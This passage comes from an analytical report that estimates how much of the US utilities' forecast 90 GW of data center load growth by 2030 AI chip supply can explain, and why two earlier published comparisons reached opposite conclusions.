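For inference, the table implies a load factor of only 52 percent. That is far below the 82 percent that Dominion reported for its large data centers in 2024, although those sites mostly predate the AI boom. Such a low load factor would be unusual, so either the servers are not all busy in the same hour and the utility needs less than 267 MW of capacity, or they use more power in quiet hours than the model assumes and the campus uses more than 1.2 TWh of electricity.

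Smith and colleagues' results also show that energy use can change without a change in capacity. Their reference case corresponds to 148 GW of interconnection capacity, assuming 50 percent utilization. Running inference servers harder adds 133 TWh, but Smith and colleagues keep the 148 GW unchanged because the country would have the same equipment. More accelerators would raise both energy use and capacity.

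Operators can also reduce peak demand per chip. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site if its software shifts unused power between racks. This works out to 2.5 kW per GPU, only slightly above the chip's 2.3 kW rating, so the GPUs could not all run at full power together. The 2.5 kW figure is close to the 2.8 kW per GPU implied by Nvidia's description of its planned Ohio site. At 2.5 kW each, a million Rubin GPUs would need 2.5 GW, compared with 4.35 GW if every part ran at its rating.

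The lower figure suits a site that mainly does inference, since training leaves less unused power to share. It is also more likely where electricity is scarcer than chips, which Ardestani and colleagues describe as the situation now. A company with plenty of chips and a fixed power connection gains by limiting each GPU's power and installing more GPUs, as Meta did, while a company short of chips has more reason to run each one at full power.

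## Estimating how much of the demand reaches the US grid

A worldwide chip forecast converted into gigawatts covers the power demand of all AI chips, wherever they run and whoever supplies the power. The utilities' 90 GW is the growth in data center load on the US grid between 2025 and 2030. To compare the two, an analyst has to subtract the demand of chips that go abroad, replace older chips, are not running yet or run on private power plants. The analyst then has to add the data center load from computing that doesn't use AI chips.

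### The US share of AI chips

Nvidia does not publish where its chips end up, but it reports revenue by region. Customers headquartered in the US accounted for 78 percent of revenue in the quarter that ended in April 2026, according to Nvidia (2026), and 62 percent in the next quarter. Sales to US companies fell slightly, from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion, while sales to Taiwanese companies rose from $12 billion to $27 billion.

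Taiwan is very unlikely to have built that many data centers in three months. Nvidia assigns each sale to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, and some direct customers are manufacturers that build servers for other companies. If an American cloud company buys GPUs from Nvidia and hires a Taiwanese firm to assemble them, the sale counts as American. If it orders finished servers from the same firm, the sale counts as Taiwanese, even if the machines go to the same building in Ohio. Nvidia (2026) warns that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the headquarters. (It used to report sales by billing location, which is no better a guide to where chips run.)

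Data on where computing clusters are located give a more direct answer. Epoch AI estimates that in May 2025 the US had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held a similar share, 71 percent, of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The similarity may be partly luck, because these companies also run data centers abroad and other owners have chips in the US.

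The location data are also incomplete. Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, company statements and satellite images, and checks them against permits. Its *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in the database are in the US, where permits and local news make them easier to find, so the US probably has a smaller share of the missing capacity than of the listed capacity.

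Three-quarters is a reasonable central figure, though BloombergNEF uses 64 percent in its chip-based model. The right share depends on which chips a forecast includes. Epoch AI's 75 percent is a share of all clusters, including those in China. If a forecast leaves out chips for China, the share should be higher, up to 88 percent (75 ÷ 85).

Smith and colleagues in effect assume that all custom chips go to the US. If a quarter of them go abroad, total US shipments in 2030 would be about 7 percent lower, since custom chips make up 27 percent of the total. The reduction would be larger if IDC's GPU counts are also closer to world totals than to US totals, as the comparison with Epoch AI's estimates suggests. Smith and colleagues' scenario cuts all accelerators by 15 percent. A 25 percent cut would lower US data center electricity use in 2030 by about 118 TWh, to 531 TWh.

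Export rules also affect the US share. In one quarter of early 2025, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of its Hopper chips to China, about 12 percent of its data center revenue for that quarter. A year later it sold none. The US government began licensing small shipments of the H200 to China in February 2026, but when Nvidia filed its report on the April quarter, it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's latest outlook still assumes no sales of data center computing products to China. If large sales resumed, fewer chips would be left for the US.

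Customs records should be a better guide than sales, because they track the hardware itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database of AI chip imports that uses them. But import counts could overstate how many chips stay in the US, because H200s bound for China must first come to the US for inspection.

### Replacement of older chips

A new chip adds to demand only if no older chip is shut off to make room for it. Suppose a company has a 100 MW data center with roughly 60,000 H100s, which need about 1.7 kW each, including servers and cooling. It replaces them with 23,000 Rubin GPUs, which need 4.35 kW each. Counting shipments would show 100 MW of new demand, but the data center would draw the same power from the grid as before.

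This effect is smaller when shipments grow faster. If chips last five years, those shipped in 2025 retire in 2030. At the IDC forecast's growth rate of 18 percent a year, manufacturers would have shipped about 8.3 million accelerators in 2025, compared with 19 million in 2030, so 44 percent of the 2030 shipments would only replace retired chips. If shipments grew by 50 percent a year, that share would be 13 percent.

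Over a longer period the correction is smaller. In Smith and colleagues' model, the number of AI servers in service rises from 4.2 million in 2024 to almost 19 million in 2030. All of the 4.2 million will have retired by then, so about 22 percent of the servers running in 2030 replace older ones. The older servers also use less power. The average server with custom chips draws 950 watts in 2024 and just over 2 kW in 2030. If the same ratio held for all AI servers, the 2024 load would be about 11 percent of the 2030 load. That share would be somewhat higher for a forecast that starts from 2025.

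Companies don't always reuse the space this way. An older building may not have the cooling for a rack that draws 227 kW, so the new chips may go into a new building, possibly in another utility's territory. That utility will forecast growth, and the utility that loses the old load may not have subtracted it from its forecast. Companies may also use old chips for longer. An engineer told Smith and colleagues that machines built for training may move to secondary clusters after a few years, where they would keep using power alongside their replacements.

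### Chips waiting for power

Chips that a company has bought but not switched on also add nothing to the load. The delay before they are switched on may be shorter than the one quarter that Epoch AI assumes. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia says the largest cloud companies put its Vera Rubin systems into production in about one month, half the time they needed for the previous generation. This is a seller's claim about its best-prepared customers, and smaller buyers may well take longer.

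Delays matter less as growth slows. A one-quarter delay idled about a fifth of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 because sales were growing fast. If the number of chips in service grows by 18 percent a year, a one-quarter delay reduces the number running at any time by about 4 percent, and a one-year delay reduces it by 15 percent.

The dates also differ, because the utilities' 2030 figure is a summer peak and chip forecasts usually run to the end of the year. If chips start running one quarter after they are sold, those running in July are roughly the ones sold by the end of March, nine months before the forecast ends. At 18 percent annual growth, leaving out the later sales lowers the total by about 12 percent.

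Some sites face much longer delays. *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, by Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects, describes a New Jersey site where the cloud company Nebius is building computing capacity for Microsoft under a $17.4 billion contract. Seven of the nine parts Nebius is to deliver depend on a 400 MW gas plant that was due to start in 2026, and as of June Nebius was still struggling to get an air permit for it. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for one of OpenAI's Stargate data centers, which was to have a 2.45 GW power plant, and Cleanview's satellite images suggest that the site will miss its 2027 opening.

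These cases show power delays, but they are not evidence of chips in storage, because a buyer who knows that a building is late can postpone delivery or send the chips to another site. Still, the problem is serious enough that Nvidia helps its customers get buildings. By August 2026 it had guaranteed up to $108.5 billion of their payments for data center sites and power, nearly all of it for the planned 4.25 GW site in Ohio. Construction there will have nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first in its fiscal 2029 (roughly calendar 2028). Many of the site's chips may therefore not start running until around 2030 or later.

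### Power plants at the data center

A data center that runs entirely on its own power plant uses chips but adds no load to the public grid. In a November 2025 report, Wilson and colleagues cite a finding by the research firm Wood Mackenzie that 9 percent of planned data centers include on-site generation, and that these projects account for one-third of the capacity the firm tracks. On average, these projects are therefore about five times as large as the others. One of them is a campus at Homer City, Pennsylvania, with about 4.5 GW of gas generation.

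Forecasts from 2026 give a similar share. *Off the grid, on the gas* (Haubert, 2026) reports that Enverus expects about 62 GW of new data center capacity in the 48 contiguous states through 2030, and on-site plants to serve 22.5 GW of new data center demand from 2026 to 2030, about 36 percent of the additions. Counting other industrial sites as well, Enverus expects on-site plants to serve 7.5 GW of new demand in PJM and 5 GW in ERCOT.

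The research firm SemiAnalysis expects more. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, suggest that 40 GW or more of data centers could run on their own power by 2028, and that such sites will make up over half of each year's additions by then. In September the firm counted 75 GW of binding orders for the equipment, as Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reported in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* ("Behind the meter" means on the customer's side of the utility's meter.)

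Developers had built far less than this by mid-2026. Cleanview counted four such data centers with a combined capacity of 2 GW, of which 1.5 GW were the gas turbines at xAI's two Colossus sites near Memphis. It expected 3 GW by the end of 2026 and between 5 and 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending on how many projects with signed tenants finish on time. Some projects don't have tenants. Fermi America describes Project Matador as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months, and the company cannot raise the money to build without a tenant. Enverus's forecast would require an average of 4.5 GW a year. That is well above the pace so far, but possible if most of the projects with tenants go ahead.

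Many of these data centers will still use the grid. Vantage Data Centers has run a Virginia site entirely on its own gas turbines since September 2025, because the local utility could not connect it for years, but plans to connect the site eventually. The design for Crusoe's Project Jade includes a grid connection as well as up to 2.7 GW of its own gas generation. Epoch AI finds that almost all such sites connect at some point, which is partly why it looks for substations in satellite images.

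Morning Energy's *Cutting the Cord* (2026), a newsletter published through Enverus, argues that developers will keep a small grid connection for starting up, for maintenance and as insurance. A connection for the full load would mean years in the queue and charges based on the whole campus. If a 1 GW campus keeps a 200 MW connection for backup, the utility has to plan for 200 MW of peak demand but will sell the campus very little electricity. A comparison of chip-based demand with utility forecasts should therefore exclude 800 MW of the campus's peak load and nearly all of its energy use. If the campus gets a full connection in 2029, the grid gains 800 MW of peak load without any new chips.

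Utility forecasts also need to be checked for how they treat on-site generation. If a utility counts a campus with on-site generation at full size, its forecast is too high, and subtracting that generation only from the chip-based estimate would reveal the error. But if the utility has already left the campus out, as PacifiCorp does, an analyst who forgets to subtract it from the chip-based estimate will overstate how much grid power the chips need.

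### Data center load without AI chips

Ordinary servers, which run websites, business software and storage, will still use a lot of electricity in 2030. In Smith and colleagues' model, AI servers use 55 percent of data center electricity and 84 percent of all server electricity. That leaves about 10.5 percent of data center electricity, or 68 TWh, for ordinary servers. Including cooling and electrical losses at the national average, they would use about 93 TWh.

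Very little of this is growth. In the same model, the number of conventional servers rises 11 percent, from about 26.7 million in 2024 to 29.6 million in 2030. If their electricity use rose in proportion, they would add only about 9 TWh a year, an average of 1 GW, which an analyst comparing chip supply with the utilities' growth forecast can nearly ignore. A comparison of totals requires adding much more. AI servers and their cooling use roughly 410 to 470 TWh of the 649 TWh, depending on how efficient their buildings are. The remaining 180 to 240 TWh, an average of 21 to 27 GW, goes to everything else, including storage and networks at AI sites.

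The estimate for ordinary servers could be too low. AI agents also need ordinary processors, and Nvidia expects its revenue from these processors to more than double in its fiscal 2028. Smith and colleagues hold the number of ordinary servers constant in all their scenarios, so their range does not include this possibility.

Cryptocurrency mining also adds to the growth. Smith and colleagues exclude it, but the utilities' data center figure includes it. Wilson and colleagues found too few forecasts that list mining separately to make a national estimate, so the 7 GW in the Texas forecast is a minimum for the country. An analyst can add the 7 GW to the chip-based figure or subtract it from the utilities' 90 GW, which would leave 83 GW. Mining companies can also replace their machines with AI servers at the same site, which requires accelerators but might hardly change the utility's load.

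### All the corrections applied to 100 GW

Suppose the AI chips in service worldwide at the end of 2030 have a combined peak demand of 100 GW, including servers and cooling. The table applies the central estimates in order.

| Correction | Assumption | Remaining demand (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in service worldwide | Hypothetical | 100 |
| Chips outside the US | 75 percent are in the US | 75 |
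| Delay and the summer date | 12 percent lower | 66 |
| Load that already existed | 11 percent of the 2030 load | 59 |
| On-site generation | 36 percent of new load | 38 |
| Ordinary servers | Add 1 GW of growth | 39 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Add 7 GW of growth | 46 |

Less than half of the original 100 GW appears as growth in the load that US utilities serve, and 8 GW of that growth does not require AI chips. The growth would be 39 GW if the US share were 62 percent and 52 GW if it were 88 percent. The estimate is more sensitive to on-site generation. If only 10 percent of new load ran on its own power in 2030, because plants were late or campuses had switched to the grid, the growth would be 61 GW. At 50 percent, it would be 37 GW.

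The table also assumes that campuses with their own power plants draw nothing from the grid. If each campus kept a grid connection for a fifth of its load, utilities would have to plan for another 4 GW of peak demand.

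## Comparing the two totals for 2030

Utilities forecast that data center peak demand will grow by about 90 GW between 2025 and 2030. The most detailed public figure on the chip side is the 649 TWh that Smith and colleagues expect US data centers to use in 2030. The utility figure is growth in power and the chip figure is a yearly total of energy, so the chip figure has to be converted before the two can be compared.

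### From terawatt-hours to gigawatts

Smith and colleagues put data center use at 192 TWh in 2024, so their forecast implies growth of 457 TWh by 2030. Spread over 8,760 hours, that is 52 GW of average demand. At a load factor of 80 percent, peak demand would grow by 65 GW. If data centers instead use half of their interconnection capacity on average, as the study assumes, that capacity would grow by 104 GW, or 17.4 GW a year for six years. The same growth in electricity use is therefore well below the utilities' 90 GW under the first assumption and somewhat above it under the second.

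These figures cover six years and the utilities' growth covers five, so the comparison starts from 2025. In the model, data center use rises by 22 percent that year, to about 234 TWh. That figure is partly a projection, because the shipment data stop after the third quarter. From 2025 to 2030, use grows by another 415 TWh, which is 47 GW on average, 59 GW at the peak and 95 GW of interconnection capacity. Starting from 2024 would overstate the growth in peak demand by 6 GW.

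| Case | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Growth from 2025 (TWh) | Average demand (GW) | Peak at 80 percent load factor (GW) | Interconnection capacity at 50 percent use (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest combination | 521 | 287 | 33 | 41 | 66 |
| Reference | 649 | 415 | 47 | 59 | 95 |
| Highest combination | 843 | 609 | 70 | 87 | Not proportional |

The peak range is 41 to 87 GW measured from 2025, which falls short of the utilities' 90 GW, but it would be 47 to 93 GW measured from 2024, which just includes it. The last cell has no number because part of the extra electricity in the highest case comes from running the same servers harder, which doesn't require a larger connection. The table subtracts the same 2025 figure, 234 TWh, in every row, but a different idle power or chip lifetime would change that figure too, so the true range of growth is a little narrower.

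The two totals also describe different times of year, which requires a smaller correction. The model counts every server shipped during a year as running for the whole year, so its annual figures describe the equipment in service in December, while the utilities forecast a summer peak. Moving the start and end of the model's period back by half a year, using the model's growth rates, lowers the growth in peak demand from 59 to about 55 GW.

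The utilities' 90 GW is growth in data center load, and Wilson and colleagues label it that way in both their breakdown of the 166 GW and a chart. But the sentence beside the chart calls it the data center load forecast for 2030, "nearly 10% of forecast peak load," which sounds like a total. If it were a total, it would almost match the chip model's 2030 total, which converts to 93 GW of peak demand.

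### Expected peak or requested capacity

If the utilities' 90 GW is the peak power that data centers will draw, it is about 50 percent more than the 59 GW that the chips support. If it is the connection capacity that developers requested, it is slightly less than the 95 GW that the same chips would need. Forecasters differ in which of the two they count, so there is no single national answer.

Wilson and Meyer call the relevant ratio load realization, which is the peak load a finished project reaches as a share of the load its developer requested. Project realization is the chance that the project opens. They recommend that every forecast include both, and found that many don't. According to Wilson and colleagues, Georgia Power's model accounts for customers that choose another utility, never build, or use less power than they expected.

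ERCOT's 2025 forecast for transmission planning mixed the two approaches. Data centers due to open between 2022 and 2024 had drawn 49.8 percent of the power they requested. Of the load due in 2024 and backed only by a signed letter, 55.4 percent was in service by February 2025. Haesler shows that ERCOT multiplied the two rates, so a 100 MW data center with only a letter counted as 100 × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW, while one with a contract counted as the full 100 MW. The forecast ERCOT filed with FERC may differ in detail, but it also included large discounts.

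AEP counts customers' commitments, which is closer to counting requested capacity. S&P Global reports that data centers account for 18 GW of the 24 GW that customers have committed to by 2030. A commitment sets the most a customer may take, and customers have reason to commit to more than they expect to use. PJM's default of 70 percent falls between ERCOT's two treatments.

Chips that need 95 GW of connections would support a forecast of 90 GW only if utilities counted 95 percent of all requested capacity, and the discounts in Texas and PJM make that unlikely. Under the assumptions in the table, a data center's peak is 62.5 percent of its connection (50 ÷ 80), which would justify a forecast of 59 GW. PJM's 70 percent would justify 66 GW. If utilities counted half of the capacity in full and half at 50 percent, the forecast would be 71 GW.

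The energy forecasts also indicate that the utilities were forecasting actual load, not requested capacity. If they had entered requested capacity and expected campuses to use half of it on average, the 90 GW would add 394 TWh a year. The other 76 GW of growth would add about 399 TWh at the national load factor of 60 percent, and the new load as a whole would have a load factor of 55 percent. The filings imply 96 percent, so whatever number the forecasters started from, they expect customers to draw nearly all of the forecast load nearly all the time.

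The right total to compare with the forecast is therefore 59 GW, which is 31 GW lower. Some of the difference probably comes from contracts that utilities counted at full size and some from campuses that no one will build, but a chip count cannot separate the two.

Leaving out the 7 GW of cryptocurrency mining in the Texas forecast reduces the utilities' figure to 83 GW and the gap to 24 GW. Adjusting for on-site generation would widen the gap, because the chip figure includes campuses that will never draw on the public grid. If 36 percent of the new load ran on its own power, as Enverus's forecast implies, the chips would add only 38 GW to the grid's peak. The right size for this adjustment depends on how many utilities left those campuses out of their forecasts, as PacifiCorp did, and there is no national count.

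At an 80 percent load factor, 90 GW of new data centers would use 631 TWh a year. Adding the 234 TWh used in 2025 gives 865 TWh in 2030, more than the chip model produces under its highest combination of assumptions. Without the mining, the total is 816 TWh, which is near the top of the model's range.

### Other estimates of the same growth

Wilson and colleagues checked the utilities' data center forecast in November 2025 and concluded that it was about 25 GW too high. They estimated that data centers were likely to add at most 65 GW by 2030, which would lower the national growth in peak demand from 166 to 141 GW. They based the 65 GW on a review of more than a dozen analysts' publications and singled out two benchmarks, one of them a chip forecast.

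That chip forecast comes from the investment bank TD Cowen, which estimated future shipments of accelerators and ordinary processors and subtracted the processors that would only replace older ones. TD Cowen's *Data Centers Part II* (2024) puts the additional power capacity at about 65 GW by 2030. Wilson and colleagues compare this estimate with the US utilities' total, but it appears to cover the whole world. The summary describes the shipment forecast as global and links the 65 GW to about 600 TWh of growth in global electricity use. If three-quarters of the equipment went to the US, the US share would be 49 GW.

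TD Cowen's 65 GW is also out of date, because it predates most of the growth in AI chip sales. As a US forecast for 2030, it has two errors that run in opposite directions, so it might still be about right by luck. TD Cowen's figure is unrelated to the 65 GW that comes from dividing the chip model's growth since 2024 by an 80 percent load factor.

The other benchmark is Cleanview's database, which listed about 60 GW of data centers due to open from 2025 through 2029. Wilson and colleagues warn that the database may not include every project, and they did not allow for the time sites take to reach full load. If the listed sizes are closer to connection sizes than to peaks, these data centers would peak at roughly 38 GW. The utilities' forecast would then be too high by considerably more than 25 GW.

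EPRI's scenarios are a more recent check, and a largely independent one, because they start from building projects. Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, in *Powering Intelligence*, use state-level data on sites that are operating, under construction or planned. (This is Tom Wilson of EPRI, not the John Wilson of Grid Strategies.) They estimate that the IT capacity of US data centers will rise from 35 to 44 GW in 2024 to between 56 and 132 GW in 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) sets out which projects each scenario includes:

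| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25 percent | None | 9 percent |
| Medium | All | 75 percent | 10 percent | 13 percent |
| High | All | All | 30 percent | 17 percent |

Blanford and colleagues' energy range of roughly 380 to 790 TWh allows a better comparison with the utilities' 90 GW than their IT capacity figures do. The high scenario adds 88 to 97 GW of IT capacity between 2024 and 2030, which is close to the utilities' figure, but they say that announced capacity shows what is in the pipeline and should not serve as a near-term forecast of peak demand. With a 2025 starting point of 234 TWh and an 80 percent load factor, peak demand grows by 21 GW in the low scenario, 49 GW in the medium scenario (about 575 TWh), and 79 GW in the high scenario.

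Even if every project under construction or in advanced planning were fully running by 2030, along with almost a third of the early-stage ones, growth would fall short of 90 GW. EPRI's range also includes cryptocurrency mining and data centers with their own power plants, so the utilities' figure should, if anything, be smaller.

The high scenario also assumes heavy use. Its 790 TWh implies an average power draw, including cooling, equal to 68 percent of IT capacity, compared with about 53 percent in 2024. At the 2024 ratio, the same 132 GW would use about 620 TWh, close to the chip model's 649 TWh. EPRI's upper figure depends on new AI sites running closer to capacity than older data centers, which they may well do.

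The forecasts differ more in their 2025 starting points. S&P Global Energy's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts data center use at 366 TWh in 2025, over 50 percent more than the chip model's figure, and at 728 TWh in 2030. That growth of 362 TWh converts to 52 GW of peak demand, a little less than the chip model's 59 GW. Subtracting the chip model's 2025 figure from S&P's 2030 figure would give 70 GW, 11 GW more than the higher of the two growth forecasts. Growth is safer to compare than totals, provided both years' figures come from the same source.

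The peak estimates for 2024 differ too. The advisory firm Stout gives EPRI's peak figure as 21 to 22 GW, almost the same as the 20 to 22 GW average that EPRI's energy estimate implies, which would mean that demand hardly varied from hour to hour. If data centers ran that steadily, the 59 GW of peak growth from chips would shrink toward the 47 GW average and the gap would widen.

### The growth left over for everyone else

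Another way to test the utilities' total is to subtract the electricity that chips can explain and ask whether other customers could plausibly use the rest. Smith and colleagues did this with NERC's forecast, which implies total US use of about 5,500 TWh in 2030. Subtracting their own data center figures leaves 926 TWh of growth between 2024 and 2030 for homes, factories, vehicles and everything else. That is a 24 percent increase, and it makes data centers responsible for only a third of the growth. They note that this result holds only if NERC's forecast contains the same data center load as theirs.

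The condition probably fails, because it requires electricity use by customers other than data centers to grow 24 percent in six years, or 3.6 percent a year. According to Wilson and colleagues, total US electricity use, including data centers, grew 0.9 percent a year from 2021 to 2024 and has not grown as fast as 3.6 percent a year in any decade since the 1970s. EPRI's high data center scenario also has growth of 3.6 percent a year, but for all customers together. If we apply EPRI's growth rates to 2024 use and subtract its figures for data centers, other customers' use grows by only about 350 TWh by 2030.

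Near-term forecasts leave even less room for growth from other customers. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects total electricity use to rise from 4,216 TWh in 2025 to 4,370 TWh in 2027, according to CNA's *US power demand to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027*. The chip model adds roughly 140 TWh of data center load over the same period, so other customers would account for only about 14 TWh of the 154 TWh increase. To reach 926 TWh by 2030, they would have to add more than 250 TWh a year from 2028, four times the growth that the EIA expects from all customers in 2027.

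Factories would be the most likely source of such a jump. CNA reports that the EIA forecasts industrial sales of 1,061 TWh in 2026, slightly below the record set in 2000. Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) reports that the agency expects industrial growth to rise from 1.2 percent in 2026 to 2.7 percent in 2027. At 2.7 percent a year, industry would add about 30 TWh annually, a small part of 250 TWh. The EIA may be too cautious, and its forecast ends before most of the large factories and hydrogen plants in the Texas forecast would open.

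The utilities' breakdown by customer type shows where the leftover growth might come from. Grid Strategies' national sum has 1,394 TWh of growth from 2025 to 2030. Subtracting the 415 TWh that chips account for leaves 979 TWh, similar to the figure from NERC's data. The table divides this growth using assumed load factors and the peak growth that Wilson and colleagues attribute to each group. Their rounded figures leave 6 GW of the 166 GW unassigned, which the table adds to their 30 GW for homes, offices, vehicles and other uses.

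| Part of the leftover growth | How it is calculated | Energy (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, oil, gas and mining | 40 GW at 80 percent | 280 |
| Homes, offices, vehicles and other | 36 GW at 60 percent | 189 |
| Data centers beyond the chip supply | 90 GW at 80 percent, minus 415 TWh | 216 |
| Energy that the peak forecasts do not explain | Remainder | 294 |
| Total | | 979 |

If the utilities are right about their peaks, just under half of the leftover growth could come from customers other than data centers. Another 216 TWh is data center load for which the model has no chips. The remaining 294 TWh comes from implausibly high load factors in the energy forecasts, mostly in Texas and PJM. If forecasters assumed that data centers run at full power all year, that would explain 158 TWh of this, and the rest must have other causes. Between 216 and 374 TWh, or about a fifth to two-fifths of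 the leftover growth, is therefore probably data center load without chips.

The test can't show whether those data centers are imaginary or the chip forecast is too low, because a forecast that missed 200 TWh of real AI load would leave the same remainder.

### What would close the gap

If mining is left out, the chips have to account for 83 GW of growth in peak demand instead of 59 GW. For each input, the table shows the value that would make the two totals equal if the other inputs stayed the same.

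| Input | Value used above | Value that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers in service in 2030 | 19 million | 26 million |
| Load factor of data center growth | 80 percent | 57 percent |
| Share of requested capacity that utilities counted | 62.5 percent | 88 percent |

A load factor of 57 percent would be very low for data centers, since Dominion measured 82 percent at its large sites. It is possible for AI, though, because the chip model's assumptions about inference imply about 52 percent for a campus whose servers are all busy at once. If AI companies build mostly for inference and user demand rises and falls together across the country, the peak could be much higher than an 80 percent load factor suggests. The utilities' peak forecast would then be about right, but their energy forecast would be far too high.

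Running the same servers harder would raise data centers' electricity use much more than their peak demand. In the case where inference servers run harder and idle at a higher power, data centers use 782 TWh in 2030. At an 80 percent load factor, their peak would grow by 78 GW, which nearly closes the gap. But the equipment would be the same as in the reference case, so much of the extra electricity would be used in quiet hours, raising the load factor.

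The number of chips is the input most likely to reverse the result. With 35 percent more AI servers, the chip-based total would rise to 83 GW, and with 45 percent more it would reach the full 90 GW. Those would be large forecast errors, but IDC's series may be off by that much, since it implies about 11.5 million accelerators in 2027 and DIGITIMES expects 26 million worldwide. Three-quarters of the DIGITIMES figure would be 19.5 million, or 70 percent more than IDC's path. If the whole 2030 fleet were 70 percent larger, data center peak demand would grow by about 106 GW, more than the utilities expect.

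The chip count could also be too high, since IDC's figures look more like a world total than a US one. If the US had a quarter fewer accelerators, peak demand would grow by about 42 GW, half of what the utilities forecast. The two firms may also be counting in different units, so the 70 percent could shrink considerably once the chips are converted to power.

On-site generation raises the number of chips needed to justify the forecast. If 36 percent of new data center load ran on its own power and the utilities had left all of it out of their forecast, the 83 GW would be only the part that reaches the grid. The chips would have to account for 130 GW in total, which would take about twice as many AI servers as the model has. In that case, even a fleet 70 percent larger than the model's would add only 68 GW to the grid's peak, 15 GW less than the utilities forecast.

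## Why two published comparisons reached opposite answers

London Economics and BloombergNEF compared the supply of AI chips with expected data center growth and drew opposite conclusions. In July 2025 London Economics found that the US would need nearly all of the world's new AI chips for its load forecasts to come true. In July 2026 BloombergNEF found that chipmakers could send the US far more chips than its data centers would have power for. Both results are more extreme than the Berkeley Lab model's, in which chips account for 59 GW of the 90 GW that utilities forecast.

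### London Economics: 90 percent of the world's chips

The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) from London Economics International, whose analysts worked backward from load forecasts to chips in four steps.

They began by adding up published data center forecasts for regions with 77 percent of US generating capacity. The total grows by 57 GW, from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030. New York, New England, Florida and the Tennessee Valley were among the places with no public figures.

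Next they estimated how much power a data center needs for each AI chip. Their results imply a starting point of 700 watts, the rating of Nvidia's H100, which they raised by 3 percent a year because newer chips draw more power per square millimeter of silicon. That gives 743 watts in 2025. They assumed that computing takes 59 percent of the equipment's electricity and that PUE is 1.2, so each chip needs 743 ÷ 0.59 × 1.2 = 1,511 watts in 2025 and just over 1,750 in 2030.

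Dividing each year's load growth by these figures gives an average of 5.8 million new chips a year, or about 35 million in all.

For world supply, they started with the 3.85 million data center GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023 and assumed average growth of 10.7 percent a year, which gives 7.9 million in 2030. Shipments from 2025 through 2030 would total about 39 million chips, enough for 63 GW. US data centers would need 57 GW of that, or 90 percent of the world's new chips, but the US accounted for less than half of world demand.

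If the missing regions expected growth in the same proportion, the national forecast would be 74 GW, and the US would need 117 percent of the supply.

### Testing the four steps

Wherever it had a range, London Economics chose low values for the load and high values for the supply, so that any shortage it found would be hard to attribute to its assumptions. It used the low forecast for California, the central US and the Northwest. Its 59 percent share for computing is the bottom of a range that runs to 76 percent, and a lower share means fewer chips per megawatt. It also counted every chip at full rated power and assumed that all new chips add to the load, although some will replace old ones.

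These precautions were too small to offset the error in the growth rates, which cover the whole semiconductor industry, including chips for phones, cars and household appliances. The 19 percent for 2024 and 11 percent for 2025 are growth in industry sales. The 10 percent for 2026 to 2028 is forecast revenue growth at foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, and the 7.6 percent for later years is growth in total wafer capacity. Accelerators use a modest part of that capacity, so manufacturers can multiply their output of accelerators while the industry as a whole grows slowly.

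London Economics also compared its 10.7 percent with growth of 6.1 percent over the past decade, which is again a figure for all semiconductors. London Economics attributes the figure to AI chips, and CIO Dive repeated this in its report on the study.

Smith and colleagues use a count of just over 7 million accelerators for 2024, close to what London Economics projected for 2030. London Economics had a lower figure for 2024, 4.6 million, mostly because it left out custom chips such as Google's TPUs. Its GPU figure was reasonable. The forecasts diverge after 2024, and by 2030 IDC has 19 million accelerators, 2.4 times as many as London Economics. The real difference is larger, because London Economics held the silicon in each chip constant, while IDC counts most future GPUs in units of a Blackwell chip with two large dies.

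Hindsight explains little of this, because analysts who followed AI chips already expected much faster growth when London Economics published. Earlier editions of IDC's forecast had put 2030 shipments even higher, up to twice as high.

The benchmark of "less than half" for the US share of world demand is also weak. It rests partly on an International Energy Agency estimate that the US had 42 of the world's 97 GW of data center capacity in 2024, but that estimate includes data centers without AI chips. The other evidence is Nvidia's revenue by customer location, which is a poor guide to where chips run. Epoch AI's estimate of a three-quarters US share, based on the location of GPU clusters, is a better benchmark. At that share, London Economics's own chip supply figure would support 48 GW of US growth. The forecasts would still be too high, but by 9 GW instead of 25 GW or more.

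London Economics made the forecasts look harder to meet than they were by assigning all 57 GW to AI chips, although some of that load is ordinary servers and cryptocurrency mines.

### The same sum with later figures

Replacing only the chip counts halves the US share. The table uses London Economics's method and its 57 GW, and also includes the 90 GW that utilities and grid operators were forecasting for the whole country a few months later.

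| Chip shipments and power per chip | Chips made, 2025 to 2030 (millions) | Load they could supply (GW) | Share needed for 57 GW | Share needed for 90 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London Economics's original figures | 39 | 63 | 90% | 143% |
| IDC shipments, original power per chip | 78 | 129 | 44% | 70% |
| IDC shipments, later power per chip | 78 | 149 | 38% | 60% |
| DIGITIMES shipments, later power per chip | 132 | 250 | 23% | 36% |

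The later power figure is 1.9 kW per chip on average. It is based on 2.2 kW per GPU at Meta's GB200 data center and assumes that custom chips, about 27 percent of the total, need half as much. If custom chips needed no power, the share in the third row would be 45 percent instead of 38 percent. The last row assumes steady growth from 7 million chips in 2024 to the 26 million that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027, then no growth.

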